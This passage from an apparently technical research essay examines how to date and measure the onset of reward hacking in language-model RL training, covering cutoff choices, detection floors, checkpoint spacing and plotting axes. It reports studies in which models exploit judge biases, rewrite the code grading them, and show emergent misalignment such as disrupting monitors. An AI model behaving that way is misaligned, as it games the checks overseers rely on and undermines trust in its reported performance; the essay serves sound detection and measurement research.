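where s is the rise in log-odds per step, here 0.078. The slower the climb, the more the cutoff matters. So the sensitivity of an onset date to its cutoff is itself a measure of abruptness. Unlike the transition width, it doesn't require the final level of the behavior, so a team can calculate it while the run is still going.

However, a fair comparison requires the same range of cutoffs. Cutoffs of 2% and 25% cover the lower part of the curve. The rise between them takes about twice as long as the climb from 10% to 90% on the squared curve, but about two thirds as long on the logistic curve.

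### Twelve onset rules for each run

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied a range of cutoffs to real training runs. Their environment, CHERRL, trains a model on open-ended tasks that an AI judge scores, and it gives the judge a known bias on purpose. The score used in training, called the proxy reward, is

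proxy reward = clean reward + αb

The clean reward is an ordinary judge's quality score between 0 and 1. It stands in for the true reward, a better measure of what the designers wanted. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a particular superficial feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so the feature was worth half as much as a perfect quality score.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and on HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations. On each dataset, they tried four biases, which favored particular words, a particular format, a warm closing tone, or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings.

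They dated each onset using the reward gap, which is the average difference between the proxy reward and the clean reward, and the prevalence of the feature among outputs with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. They smoothed both signals over five steps and recorded the first step at which both were above their cutoffs. They repeated this for every pairing of three gap cutoffs (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four prevalence cutoffs (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gave twelve candidate onsets per run. The official onset is the most common candidate, and the interval runs from the earliest candidate to the latest.

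| Dataset and bias | Most common onset | Interval | Width | Width as share of onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 steps | 4% |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 steps | 1% |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 steps | 16% |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 steps | 3% |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 steps | 40% |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 steps | 47% |

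Wang and colleagues attribute the 142-step interval to a gradual change in the format run, from the first three-part answers to a rigid template. The format also seems hard for the model to produce. When they simply asked Qwen3-4B to write in each favored style, it succeeded 66% of the time for format and at least 95% for the other three. They attribute the 46-step interval to the favored words already appearing in ordinary answers before the model began to exploit them.

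They describe narrow intervals as sharp transitions, but the range of cutoffs is too small to support that. With α at 0.5, gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 mean that 16% to 24% of outputs earn the bonus, and the prevalence cutoffs range only from 15% to 30%. These rules would give an interval of roughly 6 to 11 steps on the logistic reference curve, which takes 56 steps to climb from 10% to 90%, and less than one step on the squared curve. So the four narrowest intervals are about what climbs lasting dozens of steps would produce.

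A separate analysis of the HealthBench words run, which has the narrowest interval, supports the same conclusion. Prevalence among top-scoring outputs first reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The log-odds therefore rose by 0.098 per step and then 0.101 per step, almost exactly the constant rate of a logistic curve. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes about 44 steps. Three points from one run aren't much evidence, and a repeat with α at 0.3 slowed down after 40%, but the 4-step interval clearly doesn't cover the whole change.

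The self-praise run on HealthBench may be more abrupt when its climb is measured relative to the wait before it. If the climb was also logistic, a 6-step interval implies that it lasted about 30 to 50 steps, or around a tenth of the 460-step wait. That puts the run between the two reference curves. Early in training, answers with self-praise were less likely to be good, so ordinary training on quality may have held the behavior back during the wait.

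Counting a behavior only among top-scoring outputs makes its onset look earlier than counting it among all outputs. An answer that earns the bonus needs a clean reward of only 0.49 to get into the top group, while any other answer needs 0.99. If answers with the feature are five times as likely to get in, a feature that appears in 10% of all outputs will appear in 36% of the top group. The reward gap partly corrects for this because it includes every output.

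But the reward gap depends on α. When Wang and colleagues repeated the format run with α at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the official onset moved from step 316 to 301 to 262, even though prevalence reached 30% at nearly the same step in each run (311, 311 and 312). A gap of 0.08 requires 27% of outputs to earn the bonus when α is 0.3, but only 8% when α is 1.0. If the gap cutoffs were the same in all three runs, the earlier onset is probably due to the rule rather than to anything the model did. In the run with α at 0.5, prevalence passed 20% at step 171, although with a different smoothing method. A rule based on prevalence alone could have dated the onset 130 steps earlier.

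Smoothing matters less. If the rate jumped from zero to 100% in a single step, a five-step average would spread the jump out, and the twelve rules would give dates one step apart. Because the average is centered, it also needs data from the next two steps, so a live monitor would run two steps behind. Noise is a larger concern. The top group can contain as few as 20 outputs, and at a true prevalence of 20%, five such groups pooled have a standard error of 4 points, while neighboring cutoffs are only 5 points apart.

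There was also only one run for each combination of dataset, bias and α. The intervals therefore account for the choice of cutoff but not for variation between seeds, which could easily move an onset by more than 4 or 6 steps.

Even so, reporting an interval is better than reporting a single step. Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the onset in training logs without access to the clean reward. The best version missed the official onsets by a total of 120 steps across all six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, but the agent's choice there, step 383, is inside that run's interval. If only the distance outside each interval is counted, the agent's total error is 11 steps.

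### The detection floor

Wang and colleagues suspect that, in the two settings where the model never exploited the bias, the favored behavior was too rare for the model to discover. A record with few or no cases isn't enough to determine exactly how rare a behavior is, but it does put an upper limit on how often the behavior occurs.

If a behavior has rate p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

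p = 3/n

because ln 20 is very close to 3. After a test with zero cases, 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate. It is also the detection floor, the lowest rate that a test of that size can reliably tell from zero, since a behavior at that rate has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody experienced in a trial. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns, using the limit to assign a frequency can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

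The size of the test can determine whether a behavior seems to have been present from the start. The table gives the step at which each reference curve passes the detection floor.

| Samples per test | Detection floor | Logistic curve | Squared curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | step 45 | step 87 |
| 256 | 1.2% | step 33 | step 83 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | step 15 | step 62 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | from the start | from the start |

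A team that would report occasional hacking before training if it took 10,000 samples might report that hacking appeared around step 87 if it took only 100. Schaeffer and colleagues give small test sets as another source of apparent jumps. Smaller models in the GPT-3 family had seemed unable to do certain arithmetic at all, but with more test problems, every model did better than chance.

An onset rule isn't much use if its cutoff is below the floor. A rule that dates the onset to the first observed case isn't much use either, because taking more samples moves the date earlier even though the model hasn't changed.

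The 3/n formula also assumes perfect labels and independent samples. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless outputs, a behavior with a rate of 0.1% will disappear among the false alarms however many samples there are. Repeated samples from a few prompts can miss a behavior more often than the formula predicts. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, for an overall rate of 0.1%. One sample from each of 3,000 prompts would miss the behavior about 5% of the time, as the formula predicts. A hundred samples from each of 30 prompts would miss it about 74% of the time, because most sets of 30 prompts don't include a susceptible one.

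### Estimating rates below the floor

The most direct way to measure a very low rate is to keep sampling until the behavior appears. Hu and colleagues use a version of this called PassUntil. They sample each test problem until the model has succeeded r times, then estimate the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples. This takes few samples on easy problems and many on hard ones, up to a cap of about 100,000. They found that small models that would normally score zero had success rates of around 0.001%, and that these rates rose steadily with model size.

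They used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how a model with 2.4 billion would perform. Their most accurate prediction was for a set of programming problems, where they predicted 5.987% and the result was 5.990%. On a task of guessing movies from emoji, they predicted 0.311% and the result was 0.261%, which is still close for an ability that an ordinary test might have missed.

The method is less precise for individual problems, because Hu and colleagues set r to only 1 or 2. With r = 1, a lucky early success gives a huge estimate. If the true rate is 0.1%, 1/K averages about seven times that. With r = 2, the average estimate is still about twice the true rate, although using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes this bias. Low rates also take many samples to measure. At a rate of 0.001%, each occurrence of the behavior takes 100,000 samples on average, and this sampling must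 be repeated at every checkpoint.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common, sample from this altered model, and then correct for the alteration. If q(y) is the probability of output y under the altered model and p(y) is its probability under the original, the estimate from k samples is

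(1/k) × Σ h(y) p(y)/q(y)

where h(y) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of around 0.01%, whereas the detection floor for 500 ordinary samples is 0.6%.

Angell and colleagues also show how much ordinary tests can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained to refuse them. With greedy decoding, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Whether the behavior counts as present therefore depends on which test is used.

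Jones and colleagues account for variation between prompts by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that an output from that prompt shows the behavior. They then extrapolate from the ten worst prompts to worse ones they haven't tested. In the method's idealized form, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. If the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000, that factor is 2/3. The worst in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

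Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 samples to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Such forecasts can help a lab decide whether a behavior that never appeared in testing is likely to appear in use. But the method extrapolates from fewer prompts to more, not from earlier training steps to later ones, and it assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, so it can't predict by itself when a rare behavior will increase sharply.

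Other methods can estimate lower probabilities, but only for very simple behaviors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, in which the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), fits a simple statistical distribution to the model's internal activations, which can give an estimate even when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Neither approach carries over easily to reward hacking, which usually spans many tokens and can take many forms.

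Importance sampling may be the most promising way to study a training run after it has finished. Angell and colleagues mention fine-tuning as another way to build the altered model, and a late checkpoint that already hacks is, in effect, a fine-tuned version of the early ones. A researcher could collect hacks from the late checkpoint and calculate how probable each one was at earlier checkpoints to estimate the hacking rate during the flat stretch. The estimate would be too low if the early model hacked in ways that the late one had abandoned. It could also be very noisy for long outputs, because p(y)/q(y) is then a product of hundreds of token ratios and a few samples can dominate the total. If the method worked, it would help to distinguish a rate that had been growing all along from one that hardly changed until shortly before the climb.

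## Checkpoint spacing

Suppose a team tests one checkpoint and finds almost no hacking, then tests the next and finds a lot. The onset, where the hacking rate crossed the team's cutoff, lies somewhere between the two checkpoints. The tests can't show where, or whether the transition was any narrower than the gap between the checkpoints.

If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere in a gap of g steps between checkpoints, the best estimate is the midpoint, with a standard error of g/√12. That is about 14 steps for a 50-step gap and 29 steps for a 100-step gap. Using the first checkpoint that shows the behavior instead places the onset g/2 steps too late on average.

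The two reference curves both start at 0.09% and reach 50% at step 90. Most of the differences between them disappear when tests are far apart.

| Steps tested | Logistic curve | Squared curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 50, 100, 150 | 0.1%, 4%, 69%, 99% | 0.1%, 0.2%, 99%, 99.9% |
| 0, 100, 200 | 0.1%, 69%, 100% | 0.1%, 99%, 99.9% |
| 40, 140 | 2%, 98% | 0.2%, 99.8% |

With tests every 50 steps, the logistic curve still looks more gradual than the squared curve, but the results only loosely bound either transition width. The squared curve goes from below 10% to above 90% between two consecutive tests, so its width could be anything up to 50 steps; the actual width is about 2. The logistic curve crosses 10% in one gap between tests and 90% in the next, so its width could be anything up to 100 steps; the actual width is 56.

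With tests every 100 steps, both curves make one big jump between the first test and the second. The only sign of a slower climb is the later rise from 69% to 100%, but a sudden jump to 69% followed by a slow rise would give the same readings. If the 100-step schedule starts at step 40, the readings don't show that later rise at all.

When a climb lasts w steps and the gap g between tests is longer than w, the chance that no test lands inside the climb is 1 − w/g. For example, tests every 50 steps miss a 20-step climb 60% of the time. A team needs at least two readings from inside the climb to put a lower limit on its width, and it can count on getting them only if the tests are no more than w/2 steps apart. That means testing every 28 steps for the logistic curve and every step for the squared one.

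Plots that join the tests with straight lines can also make an abrupt onset look gradual. With tests every 50 steps, the squared curve's 2-step climb appears as a ramp that takes 40 steps to go from 10% to 90%. With tests every 100 steps, the ramp takes 81 steps, because its slope depends mostly on the spacing of the tests.

### Reversals between tests

A bracket also doesn't show how many times the rate crossed the cutoff. If a behavior is absent at one test and present at the next, it could have appeared once between the two, or appeared, vanished and come back.

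Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a reversal of this kind in two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the models with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems and gave them write access to the code that graded their answers, but never prompted them to use it. From the first step, a large share of rollouts tried to rewrite the evaluator. Most of these attempts failed because the models' own programs couldn't pass the rewritten version either. By about step 10, the models had gone back to trying to solve the problems legitimately, which rarely worked on problems this hard. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the evaluator, and successful rewrites dominated the rest of training. Both models followed this pattern across five seeds.

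Suppose Wu and Tang had tested only every 50 steps. Successful cheating would have been rare at step 0 and common at step 50, which would have looked like a single rise. Attempted cheating would have been common at both, as if the models had never stopped. Neither record would have shown the honest phase, which lasted only about 15 steps. To be sure of catching all three phases, they would have needed to test at least every 10 steps.

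The missing phase changes the explanation for the rise. A single rise fits a model that slowly discovers a rare trick, but these models attempted to cheat from the start, stopped, and later resumed. To find out what brought the cheating back, Wu and Tang used easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never returned to cheating, while Llama, which solved fewer, still did. Lowering the limit on how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase and made cheating return earlier in both models. This fits the two-output model, in which cheating spreads faster when the alternative gets less reward.

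Wu and Tang also suggest that honest practice taught the models what a passing answer looks like, and that this made their later cheating more effective. The experiment with the limit is slight evidence against this, because the models returned to cheating sooner when they learned from fewer honest successes.

Longer runs can contain larger reversals. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe several long runs in which a model learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. They don't know why this happened and think it could just be a quirk of the training process. Testing only before and after the collapse would suggest that the model hacked steadily, while testing only during it could suggest that the model had never learned to hack.

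Developmental psychologists have measured how much of this detail is lost when tests are far apart. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) took daily records of 32 motor skills over infants' first 18 months and deleted observations to simulate tests between 2 and 31 days apart. As the gaps grew, skills that had come and gone for weeks seemed to appear in a single step, and the estimated onset ages became less accurate. The distortion was severe once the gaps were longer than 7 days. One infant switched between being able and unable to stand 21 times over several weeks, but simulated monthly tests showed only one transition. Timmons and Preacher (2015) note that only 15.7% of the skills appeared abruptly in the daily records.

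Sparse tests can also hide a stage. Timmons and Preacher describe monthly surveys that showed adolescents trying alcohol first, then tobacco, then marijuana. When the surveys were ten months apart, the data no longer showed a separate tobacco stage.

Adolph and colleagues scored each motor skill as present or absent, which is why missing days produced steps. For quantities, wide gaps can have the opposite effect. An infant can grow 1.65 cm in a single day after days or weeks without growing, but quarterly measurements give a smooth curve. A behavior rate is a quantity, so sparse tests could make a series of small jumps look like a steady increase. If a report only records whether each checkpoint shows the behavior, the same tests would make those jumps look like one big step.

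### Logs and held-out tests

A training log has a rate for every step, so it can bracket an onset to within a single step. Wu and Tang could see the honest phase because they labeled all 256 rollouts in each step. Deng and colleagues have similar labels for 75,399 steps across 325 runs. Wang and colleagues also worked from logs of every step, so their onset intervals come entirely from the choice of cutoffs. Such an interval can look the same in print as a bracket between two checkpoints, but the two reflect different uncertainties, and a run with sparse tests has both.

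If the log includes the text of the rollouts, researchers can also search it later for a behavior that nobody was looking for during the run. But the log only covers what the model does on its training prompts. If those are all programming problems, the log can't show how the model would answer a question about its goals. Researchers have to test saved checkpoints to find that out, and they only have data for the checkpoints they test.

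Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report both kinds of record. Using openly available models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, they repeated an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, a side effect called emergent misalignment. They plotted the hacking rate throughout training for many runs. They also tested for misalignment, such as whether a model would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague, but they report those results at every checkpoint for only one run. For each of the others, they picked one checkpoint by hand, right after hacking peaked.

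Testing a single checkpoint can show whether a model that hacks is also misaligned, which was the study's main question, but it gives very little information about when the misalignment began. Even if the starting model is also tested, the onset could fall anywhere in training up to the chosen checkpoint. If misalignment lags behind hacking, a test when hacking peaks could also be too early to detect it.

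The run with the full record used a 7-billion-parameter model and was one of the study's most misaligned, so its timing may not be typical. The same model also drifted slightly toward misalignment when it was trained in the same way with the hacks disabled, so part of any rise in a hacking run could be unrelated to hacking.

Researchers also commonly choose checkpoints where something already seems to be happening. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) did this in *Crosscoding Through Time*, a study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One of their models, Pythia-1B, went from about 50% to more than 90% on a grammar test between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. They compared its internal features at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. As they acknowledge, the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions. Checkpoints on either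 side of a jump in accuracy are likely to differ a lot internally too, but that doesn't show that the internal change was equally fast. They also found that the internal features kept changing long after accuracy had leveled off, so a team that stopped testing at the plateau would have missed those changes.

### From a wide bracket to a narrow one

A team that has only a wide bracket can often narrow it after the run has finished. The most efficient way is to test a saved checkpoint near the middle, keep the half that contains the crossing, and repeat. If the team saved every step, six tests will narrow a 50-step bracket to a single step. Each search dates the onset for one cutoff, so measuring the transition width takes two searches, one for 10% of the final level and one for 90%.

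Bisection works properly only if the rate crosses the cutoff once. In a run like Wu and Tang's, it would find one crossing and miss the others, so it's worth checking the training log or testing a few evenly spaced checkpoints first.

Most teams don't save every step, so bisection soon runs out of checkpoints. Researchers can then go back to the last checkpoint where the behavior is still near its base rate and resume training from there, saving every step. *Sampling Development* (Adolph and Robinson, 2011) similarly describes daily samples over the critical periods of change as the ideal for studying infants. Nobody knows when those periods are until they have passed, but researchers can rewind a training run to sample them again.

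Before replaying a run from a checkpoint, researchers need enough samples to be sure that hacking hasn't started by then. At step 50 the logistic curve has already reached a hacking rate of 4%, but a test with 20 samples would find no hacking 42% of the time. A replay from that point would miss the early part of the rise.

Replaying part of a run takes fairly little compute for small models. Runs with Deng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model averaged 193 steps and took about 49 GPU-hours, so a 50-step replay would take about 13 GPU-hours. They also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged, so saving a checkpoint at every step would take little storage. A frontier model would require far more computing and storage.

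### Why a replay may not repeat the run

A replay with new randomness can turn out quite differently, as Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 300 steps, rewarding it only for solving them. They then measured how often the model admitted that a failed attempt had failed. The model had learned to do this before reinforcement learning, and the reward did not depend on it.

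One experiment restored a run's exact state at step 150, kept the same prompt order, and changed only the randomness in later rollouts. Ten continuations from that state ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%, the widest spread in eight such experiments. The median standard deviation across the eight was 10 percentage points, which is still large for models that shared half of their training.

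An exact replay is possible, but it requires more than the saved weights. Feng and colleagues also restored the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the training program and the random number generators. When they repeated a run with the same settings on the same setup, all five repeats matched bit for bit. However, tiny rounding differences were enough to change the outcome. When they tried six ways of dividing the work of each update into smaller batches, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic, the final admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. Switching to a different type of GPU can change the model's outputs from the first step.

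Feng and colleagues measured final rates, not when behaviors began. A rewarded behavior like hacking is also probably more repeatable than an unrewarded one. The share of puzzles solved varied much less between their runs than the admission rate did. In another experiment, they taught the model a stock phrase without any rule for when to use it, and after reinforcement learning its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When they tied the same phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed that rule perfectly after reinforcement learning.

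Chance affects the onset of even a rewarded behavior, but replays from later checkpoints give onsets closer to the original, as long as the checkpoint is still quiet. Under the squared law, the standard deviation of the onset falls from about 14 steps for complete repeats of the reference run to about 6 for replays from step 50 and less than 2 for replays from step 80.

If the logs show that the replay's rollouts match the original ones at every step, the new checkpoints belong to the original run and show its transition. If the rollouts diverge, the replay is a separate run of the same training, and its onset could come earlier or later. It can still show how wide a transition this training tends to produce, especially if the team runs several replays and measures each one separately. It's safer to test the new checkpoints in a separate program, because tests inside the training program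 could draw random numbers and make the replay diverge.

### A smooth curve against a break

With dense checkpoints, the team can check whether the data contain any sign of a gradual climb. A fitted breakpoint can't replace this check, because the fit returns a date even for a gentle curve. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits straight segments in this way to date the appearance of induction heads, which are parts of a model that continue repeated patterns. The paper notes that a date from a single run could be noisy. Repeating six of the training setups with three seeds each gave tight 95% confidence intervals. This is good evidence that the dates are repeatable, but not that the changes were abrupt, because a gradual change can also happen at the same time in every run.

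To test for abruptness, fit both a break and a smooth curve to the same counts. A break at step c has one rate before it and another after:

p_t = a for t < c, and p_t = b for t ≥ c

A smooth curve between the same two levels is

p_t = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−s(t − c)))

where s sets the steepness, and the climb from 10% to 90% of the way takes 4.39/s steps. If k_t of the n_t outputs at step t show the behavior, the log-likelihood of either curve is, apart from a constant,

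ℓ = Σ [k_t ln p_t + (n_t − k_t) ln(1 − p_t)]

and the curve with the higher ℓ fits better. The counts should be raw, since smoothing would spread out a jump.

The smooth curve turns into a break as s grows, so a break can never fit noticeably better than the best smooth curve. The data can rule out a break but not smooth curves in general, because the curve could be so steep that the whole climb fits between two tests. When a break fits about equally well, the useful result is an upper limit on the width. A rough 95% limit is the largest width for which the best smooth curve has an ℓ within 1.9 of the maximum.

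When the smooth curve fits better than the break, some of the improvement could come from its extra parameter. The usual statistical tables aren't reliable for checking this, since a break corresponds to an infinite s. It's better to simulate a few thousand sets of counts from the fitted break, fit both curves to each set, and see how often the smooth curve fits better by at least as much as it did on the real data.

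The number of samples needed depends on where the checkpoints fall during the rise. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% and settles at 79%, roughly the final rate in the coding run in *Steering RL Training*. The table shows how many independent samples are needed for a 90% chance of showing that a checkpoint's rate lies between those two levels.

| True rate at the checkpoint | Samples needed |
|---|---|
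| 2% | about 200 |
| 50% | about 25 |
| 70% | about 240 |

A few samples are enough to recognize the middle of a climb, so extra checkpoints usually help more than extra samples at each checkpoint. If a climb lasts five steps, taking 50 samples at each step is more informative than taking 250 at one step.

The 256 rollouts in a typical log entry might seem to be enough for any row of the table, but they aren't independent, because they come from only 16 prompts and some prompts invite hacking more than others. If two rollouts for the same prompt have a correlation of r, then n rollouts in groups of m are worth only

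n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.2, the 256 rollouts are worth 64, and the standard error at a 50% rate doubles from 3 to 6 percentage points. Testing every checkpoint on the same few hundred prompts, with one sample for each, avoids most of this problem and keeps an unusual batch of prompts from looking like a small break.

With 256 independent samples every 50 steps, the comparison would rule out a break for the logistic curve, whose readings of 69% and 99% can't come from the same flat level, but not for the squared curve. With a checkpoint at every step, the squared curve would be at about 11%, 50% and 89% on three consecutive steps, and 25 samples at each would be enough to rule out a break. But with updates this large, a real run could make most of the climb in a single update. There would then be no checkpoint in between to test, because no record of a run can show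 a transition narrower than one update.

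## The horizontal axis: steps, compute or reward, linear or logarithmic

An update is only one of the units in which researchers measure the progress of a run. They also plot behavior against rollouts, GPU-hours, reward, or the distance the policy has moved, and the same transition can look steep on one axis and gentle on another. If x is the quantity on the horizontal axis and t counts training steps, the slope of the plotted curve is

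dp/dx = (dp/dt) / (dx/dt)

The numerator is how fast the behavior spreads per step, and the denominator is how fast the run moves along the axis per step. A steep section can therefore mean that the behavior spread quickly or that the run barely moved along the axis.

Changing the horizontal axis moves the points of a plot sideways but leaves their heights alone. It can't remove the intermediate value from three consecutive checkpoints with rates of 11%, 50% and 89%, or add one between neighboring checkpoints at 1% and 90%. Within those limits, researchers can give the curve almost any slope. For example, plotting a rising rate against itself would turn even the most abrupt onset into a straight line. The choice of axis therefore needs a reason unrelated to how the curve will look.

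### Steps, rollouts and compute

Steps are the natural unit for measuring how strongly each update changes the model. But Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, warn that plots against optimization steps need precise specifications, because steps can differ greatly between runs. The coding run from *Steering RL Training* used 256 rollouts per step. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on math problems with 8,192 rollouts and four weight updates per step. Both runs lasted 200 steps, but the first produced about 51,000 rollouts and the second about 1.6 million.

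Rollouts are a better unit for counting the model's chances to stumble on a behavior. A trick that appears once in 100,000 rollouts would first appear after an average of 391 steps in the coding run, but after only about 12 in a run with steps as large as those of Cheng and colleagues.

The relationship between steps and rollouts can also change during a run. A prompt gives GRPO no training signal if all its rollouts receive the same reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to handle such prompts. The paper's own recipe drops them from the batch, while a method called DAPO keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of ones whose rollouts receive different rewards.

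Suppose that only hacks earn reward, that 0.09% of rollouts are hacks, and that each step needs 16 useful groups of 16 rollouts. Only 1.4% of groups would contain a hack, so DAPO would need about 17,900 rollouts to fill one batch. Once 10% of rollouts are hacks, it would need about 310. On a plot against steps, the long wait before the climb would look much shorter, while the climb would look about the same.

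Early in training, the run would seem to follow the logistic law when plotted against steps and the squared law when plotted against rollouts. While hacks are rare, nearly every useful group contains exactly one, so each step raises the log-odds of hacking by about the same amount. Growth per step is then proportional to p, the probability of hacking, which gives the logistic law. But the number of rollouts in each step is proportional to 1/p, so growth per rollout is proportional to p², which gives the squared law.

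Dropping prompts without replacing them doesn't change the number of rollouts per step, unless the program also skips the update when no useful prompts are left. In the same example, 79% of batches of 256 rollouts would contain no hacks. If the step counter only counts updates, it would record a wait of 100 batches as about 21 steps.

Compute is the most useful axis for questions about cost, and it is usually closer than steps to the time that passes on the clock. It differs most from steps when the length of the rollouts changes. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps, a behavior goes from rare to common between steps 80 and 100, and rollouts become four times longer at step 80 and stay that way. If a short step costs 1 unit of compute, then the run costs

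80 × 1 + 120 × 4 = 560 units

The onset comes 40% of the way through the steps, but after 80 of the 560 units, or 14% of the way through the compute. The transition takes up 10% of the steps, but it also costs 80 units, or 14% of the compute. On the compute axis, the onset is much earlier and the climb is somewhat gentler. In general, a transition's share of the compute is its share of the steps multiplied by

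(average cost of a step during the transition) / (average cost of a step in the whole run)

which is 4/2.8 here, or 1.43.

The difference matters to anyone who has to respond. At the coding run's pace, a 20-step climb takes 18 minutes. If generating rollouts takes nearly all of that time, making them four times longer stretches the climb to about 72 minutes. That is longer than the hour in OpenAI's procedure, even though the climb still takes 20 steps.

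Rollouts in real runs tend to lengthen more gradually. Cheng and colleagues fitted the same results separately against GPU-hours and steps. In their math run, the slopes of the fitted lines imply that GPU-hours grew roughly as steps to the power of 1.37, so doubling the steps multiplied the compute by about 2.6. With that relationship, the example transition would start 28% of the way through the compute and take up 10% of it, the same share as in steps. A gradual increase in length can therefore shift the onset considerably without changing the look of the climb much.

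GPU-hours also depend on how well the engineers organize the computation. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of running generation and training at the same time. Both reached about the same final performance, but one used much less compute, mainly because its processors spent less time idle. Better scheduling can therefore make performance rise faster per GPU-hour, even if the model learns no more from each rollout. Tokens are a safer unit for comparing runs on different hardware.

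### Reward

Reward is a tempting axis because it seems to measure how much a model has learned. For reward hacking, however, it is circular, because the hack itself raises the reward. In Deng and colleagues' coding environment, compiling earns 0.5 and passing real or fake tests earns 3 more. If every program compiles, a share p of them hack, and the rest fail, the average reward is

R = 0.5 + 3p

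so p = (R − 0.5)/3. Plotted against reward, the hacking rate is a straight line with a slope of 1/3, whether it took 2 steps to climb or 2,000. The plot contains no information about how fast hacking spread.

The opposite can happen when hacks replace correct programs. If hacks rise from 10% to 60% of rollouts while correct programs fall from 60% to 10%, the average reward doesn't change. A plot of hack rate against reward then shows a vertical line, even if the replacement took the whole run.

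The units of reward are also arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the transition ten times as wide on a reward axis, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the model would learn the same things. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly warns that the gap between proxy and true reward changes with the proxy's units and shouldn't be used to compare unrelated benchmarks without calibration.

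A reward axis can instead show whether higher scores still bring better work. If the proxy reward is on the horizontal axis and the true reward is on the vertical axis, the curve turns downward where further optimization starts to do harm. To find out how suddenly the model reached that point, researchers still need an axis with steps or time.

### KL divergence

Researchers have also measured progress by how far the policy has moved from the starting model. For one prompt, the KL divergence is

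KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all outputs y

where π is the trained policy and π₀ is the starting model. It is zero if the two give every output the same probability, and its unit is the nat.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this a standard axis for studying what happens when a model optimizes an imperfect score. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized language models against the small reward models and tracked both scores. With d = √KL, the true reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

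R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the runs. The true reward rises at first, peaks and then falls.

On this axis, the harm sets in gradually. The true reward peaks where the formula's derivative is zero, at ln d = α/β − 1. At twice that distance, it is still 61% of its peak, and it falls back to its starting level at 2.7 times the peak distance. The formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, which Gao and colleagues say is probably wrong, so the steep start of the fitted curve isn't evidence of an abrupt change.

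Later work supports the basic shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

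√min(KL, ln M)

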